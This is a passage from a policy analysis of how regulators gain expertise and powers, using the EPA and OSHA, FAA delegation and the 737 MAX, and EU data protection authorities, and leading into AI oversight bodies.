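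An agency's initial capacity explains little by itself. The EPA of the 1980s replaced its particle standard, but the same agency's asbestos ban did not survive. OSHA had enough staff in 1989 to analyse 428 substances, though not in the detail the court later demanded. Capacity matters more in relation to the number of rules. Reviewing six air pollutants every five years requires about one review a year, while reviewing 400 workplace limits on the same schedule requires 80. Copying the EPA's review clause into OSHA's statute would therefore have led to many missed deadlines unless each review also took far fewer resources.

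The burden of proof explains more, because OSHA didn't have to prove anything about individual substances to adopt its limits in 1971, but by 1992 it had to justify each change in detail. A limit that it could have adopted with almost no effort in the first two years was close to impossible to adopt twenty years later. Pierson's narrow sense of path dependence requires this kind of comparison between how hard a step is at two dates, although here the difficulty grew because the courts changed what they required, not because of increasing returns. The effect was greatest for substances that happened to be missing from the 1968 list, since having no federal limit became the default for them.

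OSHA was still probably right to borrow the list rather than wait for its own experts. If it had waited, workers would have had fewer limits in the 1970s, and after 1980 the agency would have had to prove each one separately. The mistake was to make the limits easier to adopt than to replace. Congress could have let OSHA adopt later editions of the list through the same quick procedure, but that would have given a private association a large say over federal law. ACGIH doesn't think its values should become legal standards without further analysis, because it ignores cost and technical feasibility when it sets them.

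The review clause helped the EPA, but it wasn't enough, since the first new particle standard took 16 years. It works partly because outsiders can sue when the agency misses a deadline. The deadline also makes it clear when a review is late, whereas nobody can say on what date OSHA should have replaced a particular limit.

Courts did stop several revisions, but they were applying standards of proof that the statutes at least partly set. In 1992 a court voided OSHA's entire package of revised limits, while in 1999 the D.C. Circuit struck down the EPA's new PM10 limits but kept its PM2.5 limits. An agency takes a large risk by updating many rules together if a court can void all of them over problems with a few.

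Lobbying is the hardest explanation to judge. Industry fought the air standards too, and the EPA still tightened them. At OSHA's meeting in 1996, almost everyone from industry and labour agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported the agency's plan. A company can sincerely favour better limits in general and still sue over one that would cost it money. Lobbying may also have had an effect earlier, when Congress was deciding how much an agency would have to prove.

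### When revision weakens protection

Recent decisions on the particle standard show how much an easily revised rule can depend on who is in office. In 2020, under President Trump, the EPA kept the annual PM2.5 limit at 12. The advisory committee was split, and the administrator stressed the uncertainties in the studies. In 2024, under President Biden, the agency cut the limit to 9 after adding newer research to its evidence. By then all the committee's members agreed that 12 was too high, but they still disagreed about how far to lower it.

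After Trump returned to office, the EPA first said it would write a new rule, but in November 2025 it asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the 2024 limit instead. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) describes this as part of a wider effort to undo rules without the public notice and comment that a replacement would require. The EPA argued that the previous administration should have completed a thorough review before changing the limit between five-year deadlines, and that it had wrongly ignored costs.

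The judges refused in June 2026. They held that the EPA must carry out a thorough review only in the five-year cycle, so it can respond to important new studies without re-examining all the others. The ruling also makes it easier for an administration to reopen a limit it considers too strict, as lawyers at Bracewell (2026) pointed out. The administration would still have to show that the weaker limit protected health with an adequate margin of safety, and explain any disagreement with the advisory committee. Kentucky's Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

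An administration can also leave a limit in place but delay its effects. States must write plans to clean up their air only after the EPA has designated the areas that exceed the limit. Silva (2026), in *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*, reported in July that a court had found the agency had broken the law and that it had until early 2027 to make the designations. The EPA also persuaded environmental groups to accept a later deadline for updating another major air rule, which a court order had required by November 2028, according to Guillén (2026), in *Major EPA air rule kicked to Trump’s successor*.

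Congress may now change the review clause. Mondaq's *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments* reports that the amendments would extend the review cycle from five years to ten and let the administrator consider whether areas could realistically meet a proposed limit. Supporters want to give states and companies more time between changes. But under the five-year duty, the EPA's particle decisions from 1987 to 2020 came about eight years apart on average. With the same proportional delay under a ten-year duty, a wrong definition could stay in force for about 17 years before the agency decided whether to replace it.

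## What happens when a regulator relies on the industry's own engineers: aviation

The EPA and OSHA began with other organisations' scientific findings. American aviation regulators have also relied on outside people. Since 1927 they have authorised private individuals to make official safety decisions, and many of those individuals work for the company whose product they are checking. This practice has lasted for almost a century and grew for most of that time, although supporters of granting powers first expect an agency to need less of this help as it hires its own experts.

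### Research came first, but in another agency

In 1915 Congress set up the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) to study flight. NACA went on to run laboratories and wind tunnels, but it couldn't tell manufacturers or pilots what to do. Legal powers came in 1926, when the Air Commerce Act let the Department of Commerce license pilots and certify aircraft. The department gave the job to a small Aeronautics Branch.

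People who want AI oversight bodies to gain expertise before powers recommend roughly this order. But the aviation researchers and the regulators worked for different organisations. The branch could read NACA's findings about wings and engines, but it still needed people to examine pilots and check individual aircraft. According to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), which five aviation experts wrote for the US Secretary of Transportation, the branch appointed its first outside medical examiners in 1927.

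Crashes preceded the next two reforms. In 1935 an airliner crash killed a US senator, Bronson Cutting, and in 1938 Congress moved regulation to a new Civil Aeronautics Authority. The law also covered fares and routes, so safety wasn't its only purpose. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 then created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). That year NACA became the core of the space agency NASA, so the country's main body of aviation researchers stayed separate from its aviation regulator.

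### How the FAA approves a design

An airliner needs three certificates before an airline can fly it. The type certificate covers the design, the production certificate covers the factory, and the airworthiness certificate covers one particular aircraft. Type certification typically takes five to eight years and has eight main steps:

1. The company briefs the FAA on its design, especially on anything unusual.
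2. The company applies, and the FAA assigns a team.
3. The FAA decides which rules the design must meet. This list is the certification basis.
4. The company submits a plan of the reviews, tests and inspections that will show compliance.
5. Inspectors check that the parts and equipment under test match the design.
6. FAA staff, or people acting for them, decide whether the evidence shows that the design complies.
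7. FAA pilots fly the aircraft to check the company's data.
8. A final board confirms that the company has completed the plan, and the FAA issues the certificate.

A company always has to show that it complies with the rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. Under delegation, the company's own engineers can make that finding on the FAA's behalf.

### From borrowed individuals to a borrowed department

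After the 1938 law, the regulator appointed private engineers, factory inspectors and pilot examiners as delegated evaluators, who check compliance on its behalf. Congress clarified the arrangement in 1950, partly because the government needed private expertise to keep up with a growing industry. In 1956 the regulator delegated work for the first time to a manufacturer rather than to individuals.

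In 1973, Congressman Jack Brooks complained that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The head of the FAA replied that using private skills was a practical necessity. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, said the problems he had seen mostly came from how the FAA ran the system. The complaint led to no changes. In 2005, at Congress's direction, the FAA issued the rule for its present system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). In 2012 and again in 2018, Congress told the agency to delegate more.

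Under ODA, the FAA authorises a unit inside the company, and the company chooses the unit's members. The FAA supervises the unit as a system and audits it in detail every two years. The government still makes some decisions, such as granting exemptions and approving unproven technology. Boeing moved to ODA in 2009, and a decade later its unit had 1,399 members, slightly more than the roughly 1,340 people in the FAA's entire Aircraft Certification Service.

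### One certificate, fifty years of changes

A manufacturer that alters an approved aircraft needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to check nearly the whole design again. Otherwise it can ask the FAA to amend the existing certificate. The changed parts, and any parts they affect, must normally meet the latest rules, while the rest can follow the rules from the original approval. The FAA can also accept older rules for a changed part if the change is not significant, or if meeting the newer rule would add little safety or be impractical.

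This resembles the use of predicates for medical devices but is stricter, because a changed part normally has to meet current rules, not just match an older part. Amendments are also common. By 2020 the certificate for Airbus's A319, A320 and A321 had 43.

Boeing's 737 had 13 by then, all to a certificate that the FAA first issued in December 1967.

| Generation | Models approved | Years of approval |
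|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1967–1968 |
| Classic | 3 | 1984–1990 |
| Next Generation | 6 | 1997–2007 |
| MAX | 2 | 2017–2018 |

The family is still growing. ch-aviation's *US FAA certifies B737-10* reports the approval of another version.

In 2012, Boeing applied to certify the MAX 8 as a change to a 1998 model, the 737-800. It listed twelve significant changes, starting with more powerful engines. The eleventh was "system revisions", which covered new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft might be about to stall. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

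Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and judged this less dangerous than a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which part of the tail keeps moving and tips the nose up or down. Pilots already trained for that fault, so Boeing and the FAA assumed they would recognise the problem and cut the power to the stabiliser. The FAA's rules didn't require a test that combined a mechanical failure with a human one. The FAA approved the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

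On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew landed safely, but the captain's maintenance report didn't mention the cut-out switches they had used. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

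### What the inquiries found

The official inquiries agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about delegation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) was the harshest. It blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it said industry had captured. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before approval.

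The Special Committee, in contrast, found delegation appropriate and effective. It reported that the FAA had delegated 35 of 93 certification plans at the start, and it considered it normal for the number to rise as the FAA grew more confident. It also asked industry and government experts whether a completely new certificate would have made the MAX safer, and they all said no. Many of those experts had built or run the existing system, and the committee's instructions were to collect information rather than find fault. But the House report is also slanted, since the majority party's staff wrote it.

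The most useful account on expertise is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional regulators. They thought extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. But the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and couldn't independently assess Boeing's work on it. The FAA office that supervised Boeing may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key technologies. The FAA also had very few experts in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, although pilots' reactions were central to both crashes.

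MCAS began as a fairly mild system for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. During certification, Boeing extended it to low speeds and made it more aggressive, but didn't consistently update the safety documents it gave the FAA. Boeing's draft pilot manual described MCAS, but the final version left it out, so the FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed didn't fully know about it. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) summarised the review as finding that Boeing had withheld key information and the FAA had lacked the expertise to understand the system.

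The Department of Transportation's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, reached a similar conclusion in 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Delegation alone is therefore a weak explanation. The FAA was responsible for approving the flight controls, including MCAS, for several years before it delegated the task to Boeing's unit, and its own engineers missed the flaw during that time. Keeping more tasks would have helped only if those engineers also had the right information and skills.

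But delegation did contribute to the lack of information. The House committee found several cases in which Boeing's delegated evaluators knew of a safety problem and raised it inside the company but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the evaluators reported "undue pressure". The FAA already knew about the conflict of interest. In a 2015 settlement of 13 enforcement cases, it had made Boeing promise that the two most senior people in the unit would not advocate for the company. Boeing paid $12 million, compared with gross profits of more than $80 billion over the roughly five years in which most of the violations occurred.

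An agency can have expertise and still not use it. The House committee also found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787. In a 2020 survey, 54% of staff in the certification service said the FAA didn't delegate appropriately.

### The case for delegation

The most obvious reason to delegate is the volume of work. Between 2013 and 2017 the FAA issued 10,340 approvals for new parts and 4,173 supplemental type certificates, which cover modifications to existing designs. It issued about twelve of these a working day, while also working on new aircraft and on the safety of those already flying. It had about 7,500 delegated evaluators. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Even if Boeing's unit members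 spent only half their time on this work, the FAA would have had to enlarge its certification service by about half to replace them.

Supporters also argue that company engineers know more. FAA engineers often come from industry but can lose touch with new technology once they leave it, while company engineers build the systems every day. Canada and the European Union delegate certification work too, as do most other aviation authorities.

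The Special Committee reports that deaths on American airlines fell by more than 99%, from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal 2019. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death, while there were more than ten million commercial flights a year in the country.

The improvement looks larger because the comparison starts in fiscal 1996, when two crashes, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, killed 340 people. The figures also leave out both MAX crashes, because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft. Better training, technology and procedures all contributed to the improvement, so nobody can say how much of it came from delegation. Still, flying became extremely safe while the FAA was delegating more and more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that delegation is reckless in itself.

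### Reform, and the return of Boeing's authority

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system, such as MCAS, that can operate safety-critical functions without a command from the pilots. The FAA must also approve each member of a company's unit. The law allows larger fines for putting undue pressure on these members, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included such allegations.

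These changes address information and pressure more directly than they address the FAA's own expertise. Two months later, Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that the department's auditor wanted the FAA to strengthen its oversight beyond the steps it had already taken. The FAA relied on Boeing's help even to correct the original mistake. A Senate Commerce Committee staff report found that, during tests to return the MAX to service, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator trials of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

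The rule on changed designs has taken longer to update. In 2021 the department's auditor made 14 recommendations, the first of which was to update that rule to deal with new technology in old aircraft. That recommendation was one of two still open in June 2026.

The FAA did take back one large task, issuing airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. It took this over from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. The FAA then announced that, from 29 September 2025, it and Boeing would issue certificates for some of these aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA 2025). Over eight months, findings were comparable in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's, according to FAA (2026), and on 20 July 2026 Boeing resumed issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft.

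Alternating weeks is a good way to run the test because the same factory was building the same models throughout. The results would be more convincing if the FAA had published how many defects each side found. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so its inspectors had good reason to be careful. And the test covered the final check that each finished aircraft matches its design, whereas the MAX's fatal flaw was in the design itself.

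The FAA still has other controls over production. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, the FAA capped MAX output at 38 a month. The cap had risen to 47 by the summer of 2026, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). In November, a new 737 production line still had to pass an FAA audit before Boeing could deliver aircraft from it, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

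### Can a regulator stop borrowing?

The FAA issued MAX certificates itself for seven years, which shows that a regulator can take over a delegated task, at least when the task is routine inspection. It then chose to give the work back so that its inspectors could spend more time looking for problems earlier in production. Supporters say delegation should work this way, with the agency's own staff moving to wherever they are most useful.

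Design approval gives less reason for optimism. The FAA accepts that it has neither the resources nor the ability to keep pace with changing technology by itself. Delegation may be part of the reason. Engineers who supervise a company's unit spend less time testing designs, and the Special Committee found that ODA had turned some FAA specialists into system managers. Delegation also saves the government money, so Congress would have to fund the work again to reverse it. Each increase in delegation then makes the next one easier and a return harder, which is path dependence in Pierson's narrow sense. However, aircraft also became much more complicated over the same decades, which could have made the FAA depend on industry even without delegation.

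NACA's early research didn't prevent this dependence on industry engineers, because its scientists didn't approve designs. An agency's own staff seem to need to keep doing enough technical work to recognise mistakes in other people's. A government that relied on third-party AI evaluators would face the same problem.

Staffing records could help to distinguish between the explanations. For each year since 2005, the FAA could count its engineers in each specialism and record how experienced they were and what share of the work in that field it delegated. If delegation removes the reason to build expertise, numbers and experience should have fallen most in the fields that the FAA delegated most, even where the technology changed little. If delegation frees people for harder problems, the FAA should have gained specialists in new areas such as automated flight controls and human factors. It had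 too few human factors specialists when it certified the MAX.

Audits could show whether the FAA's engineers can still check delegated work, but a simple count of errors would be misleading. Suppose delegated evaluators get 1% of their findings wrong, and FAA engineers recheck a random 500, which contain about five errors. If the engineers recognise all five, they will report an error rate of 1%, but if they recognise only two, they will report 0.4%. A loss of expertise at the FAA would therefore make delegation look safer, and make it easier to justify delegating more.

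To avoid this, an outside team could plant known errors in some of the files before the FAA's engineers reviewed them. The share of errors the engineers caught would measure the FAA's own skill. Repeating the test every few years, in fields where the FAA delegates different amounts of work, would show whether that skill was declining and whether new hiring had restored it.

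## Do strong powers bring staff and money? Data protection authorities

The FAA still relies on manufacturers' engineers, even though no airliner can enter service without its approval. People who want agencies to get powers first expect a strong agency to attract the staff and money it lacks. Europe's data protection authorities offer a test of this, because on 25 May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave all of them much larger powers at once, including fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Data protection law is also more than fifty years old, so it shows how early definitions have aged.

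### A permit for every register

The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970. It covered only public bodies' computer files and created an independent commissioner, who could investigate, advise and report to parliament but could not give orders. Sweden's Data Act of 1973, the first national law, was much stricter. Anyone who wanted to keep a computerised register of personal data needed a permit from a new Data Inspection Board, which could set conditions on what the register contained and who could use it.

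The permit system suited a time when computers were rare and only large organisations kept registers on them, but the work grew with the number of registers. Suppose a board has 20 officers who can each decide 250 applications a year, or 5,000 in all. It can handle 4,000 new registers a year, but if cheap computers raise the number to 40,000, it needs 160 officers.

In 1982 Sweden simplified the system so that most organisations needed only a licence, which they got by registering with the board and paying a fee. The board still required full permits for the more sensitive registers. The change reduced the workload but kept the old idea of a register, so by the 1990s a web page that named somebody could technically need the board's permission, though hardly anyone applied for it.

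Sweden replaced the law in 1998. By then, people had considered it outdated for many years, according to Mondaq's *Data Protection Laws of the World Handbook*. The new *Personal Data Act (1998:204)* regulates the "processing" of personal data, which means almost any use of it, including collecting, storing or altering it.

The permit system therefore lasted 25 years, though only nine in its full form. Workload weakened it, as it weakened the FDA's plans for reviewing devices, but Sweden's legislators openly reduced the work instead of leaving officials to stretch an exception. Companies also had little reason to defend permits, which took up their time, whereas device makers saved money by using 510(k). The final pressure for change came from the EU, which Sweden had joined in 1995. A directive adopted that year required a new law by October 1998, and this deadline served the same purpose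 as a revision clause.

The new definition soon caused its own problem because it covered everyday text. In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer at a Swedish church, made a web page about her fellow volunteers and mentioned that one had injured her foot. A Swedish court fined her. When she appealed, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that making such a page counted as processing personal data. Sweden relaxed its rules for everyday text in 2007.

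### Why "personal data" lasted longer

In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, defined personal data in a treaty called Convention 108 as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual". The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive used almost the same words, and the GDPR kept them.

One likely reason is that the definition doesn't mention any particular technology. "Register" described how organisations stored data in 1973, whereas "identifiable" depends on whether somebody could work out whom the data describe. A list of birth dates and postcodes might have identified few people in 1981, but a company that can match it against other databases may now identify many. This is what Mahoney and Thelen call drift, but here it has extended the law's protection.

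It has also given companies a reason to want a narrower definition, and a recent case helped them. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank whose sale it had arranged in 2017. The board replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the board should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

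In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice ruled that coded data can be personal data for an organisation with the key to the codes but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The board still had a duty to inform people, because that duty applied when it collected the comments and knew who had written them.

Two months later the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward a version of this idea in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital rules. Information would no longer count as personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person, even if another organisation could. Suppose an advertising company holds browsing histories under code numbers, and only a phone company can match those numbers to people. The advertising company might then be able to use the histories without following the GDPR.

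White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, opposed the change. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

Member states' governments opposed it too. Their position, agreed in October 2026 and announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the current definition. It adds wording on when someone is identifiable and on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv called this a step in completely the wrong direction. The European Parliament still has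 to settle its own position before negotiations can start. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to *Who in the EU Parliament fights for your privacy* (2026) by the privacy campaign group noyb.

Regulators and governments are actively defending the existing definition of "personal data", and there is no agreed better one, so its survival isn't a case of lock-in. But decades of court rulings and guidance, and the foreign laws that have copied the definition, do make it harder to change.

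A newer definition could spread in the same way. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that the Omnibus would put the EU's first operative legal definition of research into the GDPR. That definition could then carry over into EU copyright law and a planned law on research, although it was written for data protection.

### How early authorities shaped later law

The early authorities may also have helped create the EU-wide law that later strengthened them. Newman (2008) argues in *Building Transnational Civil Liberties* that national regulators used their expertise, legal authority and contacts with one another to push for the 1995 directive.

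Several countries had data protection laws by the 1980s, but others, including Italy, had none. In 1989 France's data protection authority wouldn't let Fiat's French office send staff records to Italy until the company had promised by contract to protect them. If more authorities had blocked transfers, companies would have struggled to operate across borders, and this risk threatened the EU's plans for a single market. The Commission had shown little interest in an EU-wide law, but it proposed a directive in 1990. EU countries adopted it five years later, despite opposition from powerful companies and some governments.

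The same power later gave the EU influence abroad. According to Schwartz (2013), the EU gained a stronger role in international privacy decisions because member states could block data transfers, including those to the United States. Newman writes in *Protectors of Privacy* that far more countries adopted the EU's strict approach than the self-regulation the United States favoured.

This is good evidence that early institutions can shape later rules, but it doesn't clearly favour building up either powers or expertise first. Hesse's second commissioner, Spiros Simitis, had few formal powers but considerable influence as an expert, and in the 1980s he chaired the Council of Europe's committee on data protection. The French authority could impose consequences for delay, which expert advice alone could not do. Newman's mechanism depends on both expertise and the power to impose such consequences.

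A rival explanation is that the countries with early authorities cared more about privacy and would have pushed for a directive anyway. Britain had a data protection regulator from 1984, but its government abstained from the final vote on the directive, so having an authority didn't guarantee the government's support. A better test would compare the authorities' joint proposals with successive drafts of the directive. Newman's explanation would gain support if the drafts adopted clauses that the authorities wanted and their own governments had opposed.

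Public attention may matter more for recent laws. *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation* (Newman, 2016) argues that business loses influence when an issue becomes prominent, because European leaders want to protect their legitimacy and campaign groups get more of a hearing. The EU was negotiating the GDPR in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. The early authorities may therefore have had more influence on the 1995 directive than on the GDPR's tougher penalties.

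### One company, one lead authority

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with the data protection authority in the country where it has its main European base. Google, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X are all based in Ireland for this purpose, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads cases about them. If an Austrian complains to her own authority about Facebook, the case normally goes to the Irish commission.

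The Irish commission investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute by a binding vote, and the Irish commission issues the final decision. The GDPR set deadlines for these later steps but none for the investigation.

The rule spares companies from answering to 27 authorities about the same conduct. It also means that a country of about five million people pays for much of the supervision of the largest technology companies on behalf of some 450 million people.

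Ireland has issued very large fines. By January 2026 it had imposed eight of the ten largest under the GDPR, and its total was almost four times that of France, which came second, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*. National authorities together issued €1.15 billion in fines in 2025, by the European Data Protection Board's count in MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*, and Ireland accounted for nearly half of that. Five of its largest fines were:

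| Company | Subject | Inquiry opened | Decision | Fine (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook) | Data transfers to the United States | 2020 | 2023 | 1,200 |
| TikTok | Data transfers to China | 2021 | 2025 | 530 |
| Meta (Instagram) | Children's data | 2020 | 2022 | 405 |
| Google | Location data | 2020 | 2026 | 403 |
| LinkedIn | Targeted advertising | 2018 | 2024 | 310 |

By September 2026, companies had paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines that Ireland's data protection authority had imposed, or less than half of one per cent, according to the Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and companies often appeal first. If a fine counts as enforcement only once it has survived a court challenge, most of Ireland's record is still undecided.

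### Did the money follow?

Ireland's authority has grown from a little over 100 staff at the end of 2018, when its annual budget was about €12 million. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives funding of €29.1 million for 2025 and 295 staff at the start of 2026, about 50% more staff than three years earlier. But the Irish government had begun to raise the budget around 2015, when the EU was still negotiating the GDPR. The government may have been preparing for the new powers, or responding to the technology companies that had moved to Dublin.

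The commission's workload has grown faster than its staff. New cases rose by 45% in 2025, to 16,160, while staff numbers rose by about 18%. The commission closed 11,734 cases, over 4,000 fewer than it received. It noted that many complainants had used AI, which made their paperwork longer and more complicated.

Total headcount also overstates how many people can investigate technology companies. The commission must by law handle individual complaints, and 42% of those it received under the GDPR in 2025 were about requests to see personal data. Many arose from employment disputes or poor customer service. But the commission also recruited specialist lawyers that year, and "regulatory technologists" at two grades.

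The Irish Data Protection Commission's bargaining over its 2026 budget suggests that powers give an agency an argument for money but don't guarantee that it gets any. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) reports that the agency asked for about €10 million more and received about €3 million. In its request, it pointed out that the European Commission had 270 people and €55 million to enforce a single law, the Digital Services Act. The Irish agency had about 280 people and €29.4 million for all its work.

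The European Commission charges the largest online platforms a fee to cover the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act, while the Irish authority depends on the national budget and its fines go to the Irish treasury. The fines it has announced would fund it for about 150 years at the 2025 rate, but the amount companies have paid wouldn't cover one year. Like the FDA's fees after 1992, this suggests that bodies with powers get money most reliably when a law specifies where it will come from.

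The rest of the EU provides stronger evidence that powers aren't enough, because all the authorities have the same GDPR powers. The GDPR also requires each country to give its authority the resources it needs, but the European Commission's first review of the law, in 2020, found that resources were unequal and workloads were rising, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The agency then conducted 70 interviews with authorities in all 27 countries between June 2022 and June 2023 for its own study (Riehle, 2024, *GDPR in Practice*).

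Most authorities said they lacked the resources to do their job, according to National Law Review's *EU Agency for Fundamental Right's Report on GDPR in Practice* (2024). Officials have a reason to say they need more money, so we can't tell from their answers how large the shortage was. But the authorities all have the same powers, so the differences between countries probably come from national budget decisions.

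### Why cases take years

A shortage of experts is one explanation for slow cases. In 2022, 45 people left the Irish authority, nearly a quarter of its staff, and 45 joined. A new investigator who takes over a half-finished case has to learn it before moving it forward. A lack of money wasn't always the problem, since the authority had underspent in earlier years. In 2025 the government's public spending department told the authority to pause recruitment for four to six weeks. The authority had planned to hire 78 people that year, and 66 joined.

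But a general staff shortage doesn't explain why some cases move much faster than others. The authority opened the Instagram and Google inquiries in the same year and issued almost identical fines, yet the Instagram inquiry took about two years and the Google inquiry about six. *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry* (Duball) reports that the Google case covered three separate features, each with its own violations, which may account for some of the difference.

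Procedure can add delay even where there are enough experts. A company has the right to see the case against it and reply, and then other countries' authorities can object to the draft decision. In November 2025 the EU agreed a regulation to harmonise procedure in cross-border cases. Investigations will normally have to finish within 15 months, or within 27 months for the most complex cases. Four of the five inquiries in the table would probably have exceeded even the longer limit.

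National incentives are harder to measure. Ireland benefits from hosting technology companies, so its government may not want an aggressive regulator. The best evidence for this is more about the size of fines than the speed of cases. In 2021 the Irish authority proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million, but a ruling by the European Data Protection Board led it to raise the fine to €225 million. In the 2023 Facebook case, the Irish authority's draft decision included no fine, and the other authorities forced it to impose a record €1.2 billion.

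These disputes could reflect honest disagreements about the law. The Irish authority says it is unfair to describe it as soft on large companies, and the other authorities accepted its 2025 decision against TikTok without a formal dispute. The Irish authority also told its government that the authority's reputation supports confidence in Ireland as a place to do business. If that is right, Ireland has an economic reason to fund the authority well.

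Purely Irish cases help separate the three causes of delay, because they involve neither the one-stop-shop nor a multinational. In 2025 the authority concluded an inquiry, opened in 2021, into the government's use of facial matching for its Public Services Card. The inquiry took nearly four years, about as long as the TikTok case. Slow work inside the authority therefore seems to explain a good deal of the delay, though the authority might also have been cautious about punishing its own government. One case is too few to settle this. A fuller comparison would match domestic and cross-border inquiries that were equally technical, and count the months each spent with investigators, with the company's lawyers and with other authorities.

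### What a budget comparison would need to show

Comparing budgets before and after 2018 could show whether powers attracted money, but the raw figures could mislead. Suppose an authority's budget doubles from €10 million to €20 million while prices rise by 25%. The new budget is worth €16 million in the old prices, a real increase of 60%. If the budgets of similar regulators in the same country that gained no new powers grew by 40% in real terms over the same period, the new powers could explain only the remaining 20 percentage points. If the number of cases also doubled, the authority would have 20% less to spend on each one in real terms.

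The budget data should start well before 2016, when the EU adopted the GDPR, because governments had two years to prepare before it applied. If the new powers brought more money, data protection authorities' budgets should have risen faster once governments knew those powers were coming, and by more than other regulators' budgets in the same country. A steady rise that began earlier would suggest another cause, such as the growth of the technology industry.

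All the authorities gained their powers on the same day, so researchers also need some other difference between them to make the comparison. One option is to compare countries that host many multinational companies with those that host few, though hosting these companies increases an authority's workload and its country's tax revenue. Researchers would also need to count technologists separately, since an authority can double its staff without hiring anyone who can examine an algorithm.

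The new procedural deadlines take effect in 2027. If cases then speed up at both well-funded and poorly funded authorities, procedure was probably the main obstacle. If only the well-funded authorities meet the deadlines, staff and money mattered more.

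## AI oversight bodies built in different orders: the EU, the UK and the US

Europe's data protection authorities all received the same powers on the same day, but governments overseeing advanced AI have taken different routes. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test AI models but gave it no power to make companies cooperate. The European Union passed a law in 2024 with duties and large fines, which it enforces with a small technical staff. Private arrangements also became important in 2026. In these, a developer gives an outside evaluator access and decides how much of the evidence the public may see.

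### The EU: strong powers and 36 people

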